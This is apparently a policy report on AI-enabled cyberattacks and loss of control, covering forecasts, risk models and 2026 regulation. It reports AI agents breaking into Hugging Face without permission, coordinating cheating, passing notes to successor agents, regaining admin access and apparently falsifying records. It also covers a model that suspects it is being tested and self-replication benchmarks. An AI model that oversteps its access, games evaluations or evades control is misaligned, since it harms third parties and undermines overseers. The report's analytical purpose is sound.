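Mythos 5.2 did this about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, but its outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Some of the improvement could therefore come from recognizing a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behavior harder to predict. Even at a true rate of 3.1%, an agent that met 22 independent opportunities would have an even chance of taking at least one.

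### Self-replication

Operators can usually stop a misbehaving agent by shutting down the computers it runs on. An agent that could copy itself to other machines might survive this. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from AISI, was an early attempt to measure the skills an agent would need to copy itself. It divides them into obtaining money and computing power, stealing a copy of the model, installing it elsewhere and keeping it running.

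The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, this was true of only nine groups. The standard is low, because a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts meets it. Models could rent computers and copy files from weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

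Scores then rose quickly. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), two leading models scored above 60% on its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% for models from 2023. AISI still judged that a real-world attempt would be unlikely to succeed, because the tests simplified the conditions.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about the same skills from outside the laboratory. When Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its software, it first failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email service that did not require one. OpenAI's agents ran commands on other organisations' computers for days. Self-replication would require these abilities, among others, but Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself out of its test environment. The only things OpenAI's agents are known to have stolen from Hugging Face are login details, data and code.

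Agents may not need to copy themselves to continue a project. The first agent to post on the July message board was running out of its budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then coordinated much of the cheating. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI supplied these successors by continuing to launch new tests.

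### How far the cases support fears of losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts an incident as a loss of control only if regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and none of these incidents met that definition. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI shut down the models. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs.

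The investigators also found little evidence that the agents tried to resist people. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but there were only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to hide from humans. The investigators' searches could have missed stronger examples.

The cases provide evidence about capability, propensity and access, the report's three conditions for loss of control. The agents were able to break into a working technology company, and many carried on after recognising that they had no permission. The tests gave them the time and computing power to do it. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, warned that a system may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change. An agent in an office may have fewer reasons to attack anything, but it may have access to email, customer records and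 payments that a test would never include.

The eight-day delay between the first commands on Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's alert is more worrying than the agents' ability to resist a shutdown. OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but it did not know that its agents were attacking another company. More capable agents could do far more damage in that time.

OpenAI was also able to stop the agents because it ran all of them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison, argues that the message board had the two parts of a computer worm: instructions that change what an agent does, and agents that pass those instructions on. Personal assistants that read one another's emails and shared documents could spread such instructions the same way. The assistants would belong to many people, so no single company could shut them all down.

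## Expert forecasts and risk models

Past incidents give little idea of how likely an outbreak among personal assistants is, or how much damage AI-run attacks will do next year, so governments turn to expert judgement. Forecasts are evidence too, and anyone can score them later if the forecasters gave a probability, a date and a clear definition of the event.

### Scoring the NCSC

The NCSC has published two assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both draw on classified intelligence as well as public material, and both use a set of terms that British intelligence analysts share:

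| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

A common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score, where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Score = (p − x)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If "unlikely" means 30%, a forecaster who calls an event unlikely scores 0.09 when it doesn't happen and 0.49 when it does. A forecaster who calls an event "almost certain" scores about 0.95 when it doesn't happen. Calling one event "unlikely" and being wrong is a fairly small mistake by comparison, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

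In 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, mainly by improving existing methods. It thought sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to be limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and money. It expected AI to give novices "significant uplift", from a low base, in deceiving people, but none in moving through a network after a break-in.

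The forecast for novices fits RAND's trial for AISI, in which 2025 chatbots helped beginners mostly with the first questions. The NCSC's forecast that AI would add very little to states' ability to move through networks looks too low. Anthropic caught a state-sponsored group using an agent for this in September 2025, four months before the forecast period ended. The NCSC was right that a well-resourced group would do this early, but its reasoning was partly wrong. It expected training on good data to remain crucial, and this group instead built software around a commercial coding agent.

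### Fully automated attacks before 2027

In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it unlikely that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" would be developed by 2027. It said skilled attackers would need to remain in the loop.

Some specialists thought attackers had come close to this within months. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, call the September 2025 espionage campaign the first documented autonomous cyberattack. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as apparently the first known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. But people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the campaign was not fully automated.

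The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better candidate, because no person directed it. It was also an accident during a test. GPT-6.2 Astra later completed whole attacks on AISI's Zero Energy range without help, though nobody was defending the network.

If "development" means the capability exists, the NCSC's forecast looks wrong with a few weeks to go. If it means criminals or states are using such systems against real organisations, the public record still supports the forecast. "To 2027" could also include all of 2027. The forecast scores about 0.49 or 0.09 depending on these readings, so it is weak evidence of how well the NCSC forecasts. The statement about skilled attackers, which carried no probability term, has fared worse, since the July agents managed without skilled attackers.

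The other main judgements from May 2025 are easier to compare with events:

| Judgement | Term | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes intrusions more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Many individual cases, but national statistics do not isolate AI's effect |
| More kinds of attacker gain access to AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | Students, an activist and criminal groups have used agents |
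| AI mostly strengthens existing methods | Highly likely | Most known attacks relied on familiar weaknesses |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Anthropic initially limited its strongest model to about 200 organisations |
| There will be a technical surprise | Likely | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded AISI's trend |

The NCSC's "almost certain" judgement is the hardest to disprove because it gives no amount. Its claim that only highly capable states would harness AI's full potential in advanced operations is easier to disprove, and students' agents finding possible zero-days in network devices is evidence against it. "Full potential" is vague enough that the claim could still hold, but the NCSC seems to have been right about the direction of change and too cautious about how fast and how widely capability would spread.

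### The International AI Safety Report

Expert reviews can also go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to TechInformed, its cyber chapter concluded that AI could do only a limited amount without people because it could not reliably complete long, multi-stage attacks. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

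By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was solving AISI's hardest range every time. The February conclusion fairly described the evidence at the time, but it would have been a poor basis for a policy meant to last a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. That judgement has held up better, since OpenAI could still shut down its agents after they broke into another company. According to Inside Privacy, the report's experts also warned that autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. OpenAI, for example, took eight days to notice the July attack.

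### Agents as tools and as threat actors

IAPS's 2026 report *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* defines a kind of system more dangerous than any yet seen, one that could plan and run attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. To qualify, an agent would have to match at least the third level of a five-level RAND scale, equivalent to about ten experienced hackers spending several months and up to $1 million on one operation. The top level covers states that can devote 1,000 people and $1 billion to an operation.

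Hacking skill alone would not be enough. IAPS lists five further things the agent would need to do:

- set up and maintain the computers it runs on
- coordinate many copies of itself
- obtain money and computing power
- avoid detection and shutdown
- adapt to new defences and improve its own abilities

The July agents could coordinate, but they depended on computers that OpenAI paid for and could switch off. An operator could give its agent money and computers, so an agent that can't get them on its own could still be a powerful weapon.

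IAPS treats AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks both as tools and as possible threat actors. An agent is a tool when it carries out an attack for a state or a criminal group. It becomes a threat actor if its operators lose control and it can keep itself running. Just Security summarises three ways operators could lose control: the agent's goals differ from theirs, an adversary takes it over, or several agents interact in ways nobody planned. IAPS considers such a loss of control unlikely with the earliest systems. If it did happen, deterring states and criminals would not stop the agent, because it would no longer have an operator.

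IAPS offers a rough date by asking when models will reach a time horizon of one working month, or 192 hours, at a 50% success rate. If the current horizon is H0 hours and doubles every d months, the wait is:

Months = d × log2(192 / H0)

| Starting point | Doubling time used by IAPS | Result | Result with newer doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks: 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025 | 7 months | Late 2028 | Mid-2027, at 3.6 months |
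| Cyber tasks: 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 | Spring 2028, at 4.7 months |

The last column applies METR's November 2026 rate and AISI's February 2026 rate to the same starting points. This makes the dates one to two years earlier, although METR and AISI measured the newer rates using somewhat different tasks or success rates. IAPS calls its dates a sketch. A 50% success rate is too low for steps that an attacker can try only once, and neither set of tasks tests whether an agent can stay hidden for months or pay for its own computers. The date would depend on whichever of these skills takes longest to develop.

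RAND's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) is more cautious, treating the timeline and exact capabilities of AI-run operations as unknown. It gives governments questions to help them choose a response, which might involve law enforcement, diplomacy, finance or the military, and recommends practising with simulated crises. This approach doesn't depend on predicting the date correctly, although it can't be scored as a forecast can.

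### From test scores to expected harm

None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much damage to expect. Quantitative risk models are meant to provide one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives an example of the intended output: if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, there is a 90% chance that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A regulator could compare that figure with a limit set in advance, but could not do so with a hacking score alone.

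Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The work comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each model multiplies four factors:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

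The researchers first used past incidents and expert review to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. They then asked how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps and multiplied the chance of each step, given success at the one before. Finally, they drew many random values from each expert's range of estimates and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals.

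The estimates take a lot of work to produce. In the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert would have had to supply 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons. Nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached agreed to take part. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results.

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage by top states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall may come from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed the rare, very costly outcomes that had pulled the average up.

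Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts on small-company ransomware. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, by as much as 70%. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts, so they may understate the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

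### Why attempts can matter more than success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula but counts only the difference between harm with AI and harm without it. An example with invented numbers shows how much that difference depends on which factor AI changes. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each successful attack causes $200,000 of damage.

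| Invented case | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Expected annual harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 10% | $10 million | – |
| AI raises success by a fifth | 5 | 12% | $12 million | $2 million |
| AI raises attempts tenfold | 50 | 10% | $100 million | $90 million |
| AI does both | 50 | 12% | $120 million | $110 million |

SaferAI calculates each factor's share of the total increase by comparing logarithms. If AI multiplies the number of attempts by 10 and the success rate by 1.2, the total rises 12-fold. The higher success rate accounts for ln 1.2 / ln 12, or about 7% of the change, and the additional attempts account for the other 93%.

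The factors can also affect one another. If ten times as many attacks put defenders on alert and the success rate dropped to 3%, the total harm would be $30 million, three times the original, even though each attack would be much less likely to work.

In SaferAI's own models, the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any scenario, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit it. That judgement predates most of the evidence on agents. The September 2025 campaign, for instance, suggested that agents could let the same people run several times as many attacks.

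### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The formula leaves out how defenders use the same technology. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) concludes that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because they used it to monitor large networks and respond immediately, but gives three reasons why this might change.

Cost can favor attackers, because the strongest models need a lot of computing power and a defender has to check every system while an attacker can choose a few. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy was $168. At that price, testing 2,000 systems would cost $336,000, while attacking ten of them would cost $1,680. The comparison is different for a software maker, whose search for flaws can protect every customer.

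Automation could also end a shortage of skilled labour. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which Withers sees as one reason cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) agrees that the shortage of experts has been the main obstacle to cyberattacks achieving broad, lasting effects. But attackers have also struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to work within complicated secrecy rules. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease these problems less evenly, so more labour would not automatically make cyberattacks decisive in a war.

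Withers's third reason is that attackers can tolerate more mistakes than defenders. A criminal can ignore a failed attempt or damage to a bystander, while a hospital cannot let a defensive agent shut down the wrong machine.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI helps defenders. Mosk compared 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to those firms, the organisations with early access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, or about two thirds.

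The exploited share fell because more vulnerabilities were disclosed, while the number exploited didn't change. Suppose that attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, and that disclosures then rise to 2,500 while attackers still exploit 14. The share falls from 1.4% to 0.56%, even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk's results are good evidence that publishing more flaws did not give attackers more to exploit, but weaker evidence that defenders removed flaws attackers would otherwise have used. That benefit could take longer than a few months to appear.

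Other firms may have benefited too. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes. The NCSC expected a divide between organisations that keep pace with AI and a large number that do not. AI could therefore help the makers of major software but leave a small hospital that updates its machines twice a year worse off.

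### The least certain inputs

SaferAI's human experts disagreed most about how many attackers there would be, how often they would try and how much damage they would do. The disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Estimates of how likely attacks were to succeed varied less, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Past data does not resolve these disagreements, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

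Damage is especially hard to estimate because a few disasters can account for most of the average. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost over $10 billion. If one successful attack in 10,000 did that much harm, it would add $1 million to the average damage per successful attack, five times the $200,000 in the invented example. Murray and colleagues did not model such extreme events separately.

They also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and left out improvements in defence. A modeller could account for safeguards by adding the chance that an attacker gets past them to the formula as another factor. The formula starts with the number of human attackers, which is zero for attacks that nobody ordered. For those attacks, a modeller could instead use the number of agents running and the chance that each one attacks, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance in ordinary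 workplaces.

Better hacking tests would reduce only part of the uncertainty. Suppose that the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the chance of success by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about 7:

exp(√(3 × (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 7.0

Measuring the chance of success perfectly would reduce the overall uncertainty only to a factor of about 6.7. Reducing the uncertainty about damage from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 would bring the overall factor down to about 5.2.

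## What governments test and regulate

Governments have had to write rules while estimates of the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks are still uncertain. The US federal government built its 2026 review of new AI models around a test of hacking skill. Laws in the European Union and California cover both hacking and models that escape human control.

### The US order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from a think tank, traces the order to that announcement. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review of new models in four steps:

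1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
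4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Developers can also ask whether an unfinished model would qualify. They take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The 30 days are counted back from the first planned release to partners. A model that its developer never intends to release has no such date. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a research model of this kind. OpenAI could have asked the government to assess the model, but nothing in the order would have prompted the company to.

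Much of the order concerns defence. CISA had 30 days to issue instructions for protecting civilian federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had the same deadline to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws, confirms the findings and helps distribute patches, tasks that delayed Project Glasswing.

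Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only this part of the order mentions AI agents, and it treats them as tools for criminals. "Cyber" and "cybersecurity" appear more than a dozen times in the order, counting the names of agencies and officials. The order does not mention autonomy, loss of control, or biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

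### A framework the public cannot read

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. White House staff went through it with selected companies on 4 August, and the companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

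The order classifies the cyber test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Read literally, "national security risks" could include an agent that its developer cannot control, which would make the framework broader than the order's cyber test. Without clear definitions, outsiders can't tell whether officials read it that way.

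During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. These measures could help contain a misbehaving agent as well as prevent theft, but they last only 30 days. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for public release instead of early versions. By then, a company's staff and research agents may have been using the model for months.

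The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, so it doesn't cover Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary arrangement has little effect on a foreign company that doesn't want the US government's goodwill. American officials had considered other ways to limit the use of Chinese models, including trade restrictions, but hadn't chosen one by August.

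Secrecy also affects competition among American companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest developers have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the framework.

### How voluntary the review is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

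The Center for American Progress argues that these events amount to de facto licensing, because a company that has seen a rival lose its product will not feel free to refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

The evidence that the export controls on Anthropic influenced OpenAI's launch is the timing and what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI did change its launch at the government's request, but only the company knows how far the controls influenced that decision. The controls came from a different legal power than the June order, so repealing the order would not remove them. The think tank, which opposes much of what the administration does, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that officials can block a model under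 unpublished rules, without oversight by courts or Congress.

### The American and British testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department runs the government's unclassified tests. In June 2025 the department changed its name from the US AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that did not include loss of control.

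CAISI's access to models has since grown. In May 2026 the department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* links the agreements to alarm in Washington about AI-enabled cyberattacks and adversaries using the models as weapons. The Biden administration had made similar arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

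CAISI studies agents mostly as a security problem. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing them, including against attackers who take over an agent and against agents that pursue the wrong objective with no attacker involved. The June order then gave the NSA the decision about covered models. CAISI's parent agency has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not list it among the bodies the NSA must consult on the decision itself.

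In February 2025 the British government also renamed its institute, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (AISI), and announced a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. AISI has continued to study risks other than cyberattacks despite the new name. Two months later it published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* measured the same skills again.

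AISI also examines whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend, so this work concerns how models tend to behave, not how well they can hack.

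Britain's AISI and America's CAISI differ more than their similar names suggest. AISI has a broad research programme, despite the word "security" in its title. CAISI has a narrower written remit, and the classified cyber test takes place at a spy agency. Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model.

### The Five Eyes warning and the guidance on agents

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 22 June 2026 the heads of its members' cyber security agencies warned business leaders that AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

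They gave the familiar advice to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for a break-in. The statement warns about malicious people who use AI and about flaws in AI systems. It doesn't mention agents, autonomy or loss of control, although Australian, British and American agencies had all endorsed advice about agents only a month earlier.

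That advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), divides the risks of agents into five groups:

- privilege, such as an agent with more access than its job requires
- design and configuration
- behaviour
- structure, meaning how agents and other systems connect
- accountability

The section on behaviour covers attacks that nobody ordered. After the gym-booking case, Australia's cyber agency pointed to that section, which warns that an agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with what the user wanted, as GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports.

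The guidance also recommends human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before an agent deletes critical records. Until standards improve, "organisations should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly", according to a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. In its own advice, reproduced by New Business, the NCSC tells organisations to prepare incident plans for "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control".

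The agencies therefore know about the broader threat model, but they treat agent behaviour as part of cybersecurity. This approach suits a company worried about an assistant that can access its customer records. The guidance is for organisations that adopt agents, so it puts no duty on the developers who train them.

### The NCSC's December statement

AISI's Zero Energy results prompted Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, to issue a new warning on 1 December. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for all organisations. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, from the news desk of the IT company KBY Technologies, quotes much of the rest of the warning.

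The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic security standards. It expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks. It warns against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

The NCSC says open models will probably gain similar ability during 2027. AISI has reported that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. At that rate, they would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and May 2027. The NCSC also says that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date now, which would include its own forecast from May 2025.

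The advice is to remove internet access from anything that does not need it, take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and install patches on exposed systems within hours. These measures would protect a network from an agent whether or not a person ordered it to attack. They would offer much less protection against an organisation's own agents, which already have access to its systems.

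### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how to do this. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the duties in the Act apply to them either way. The code lists four risks that signatories must always assess:

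- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is a looser definition than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It doesn't give cyber priority over the other risks it covers. It calls for serious security breaches to be reported within five days, and these include a model copying itself out of the company.

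The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). A hypothetical company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

The first investigations may concern agents that nobody told to attack. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

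The outcome could depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the kind of testing at issue, The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The exemption fits OpenAI's research model, which the company never planned to sell, better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had begun releasing to partners in June. If the lawyers are right, the EU's law names loss of control but may not apply to the testing in which the clearest cases have occurred.

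### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing something on a list in the law. The list includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which combines hacking and autonomy, and evading the control of its developer or user.

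Large developers must explain how they manage such risks from models they use only internally, and must regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state. This gives California information about research models that the US order does not provide.

The reporting thresholds are high, though. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether the law would require a report of a similar attack could depend on how a regulator judged the agents' attempts to falsify their records.

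New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, far less than the largest European fines. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a similar law that adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

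An audit or a safety framework could reveal weak isolation of test agents before an accident. A company files an incident report only after an accident, and only if it notices the accident, which OpenAI was slow to do in July. Monitoring therefore matters more than a 72-hour reporting limit, because the 72 hours begin only when the company notices.

### Bills in Congress

The July attack also prompted federal bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress describes that bill and the Frontier Act as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models and the lack of rules for restricting them.

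The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. The second bill would help Congress learn of attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but only after someone had reported them to the department.

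In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development, Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, a priority for the next Congress. Neither proposal depends on a malicious user, so both belong to the broader threat model. None of these bills is law, so they are evidence of some legislators' concerns rather than of government practice.

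### Britain and China on human control

On 30 November 2026, the day before the NCSC's statement, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

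Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British developers therefore have no new duty to keep control of their models. Within two days, the British government issued a general appeal about autonomy and specific instructions about cyberattacks, and an IT department could act only on the instructions.

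Chinese officials have moved in the same direction. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that rapid self-improvement could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about such risks in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Such an essay can signal a change in priorities, but it does not bind Chinese companies.

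### Where the cyber focus holds and where it fails

The main measures already in effect differ most in what triggers them and whether they bind anyone:

| Measure | What triggers it | Names cyber? | Names autonomy or loss of control? | Binds developers? | Covers models used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | A classified cyber test | Yes | No | No | Only if the developer volunteers |
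| Five Eyes warning, June 2026 | Nothing; it is general advice | Yes | No | No | No |
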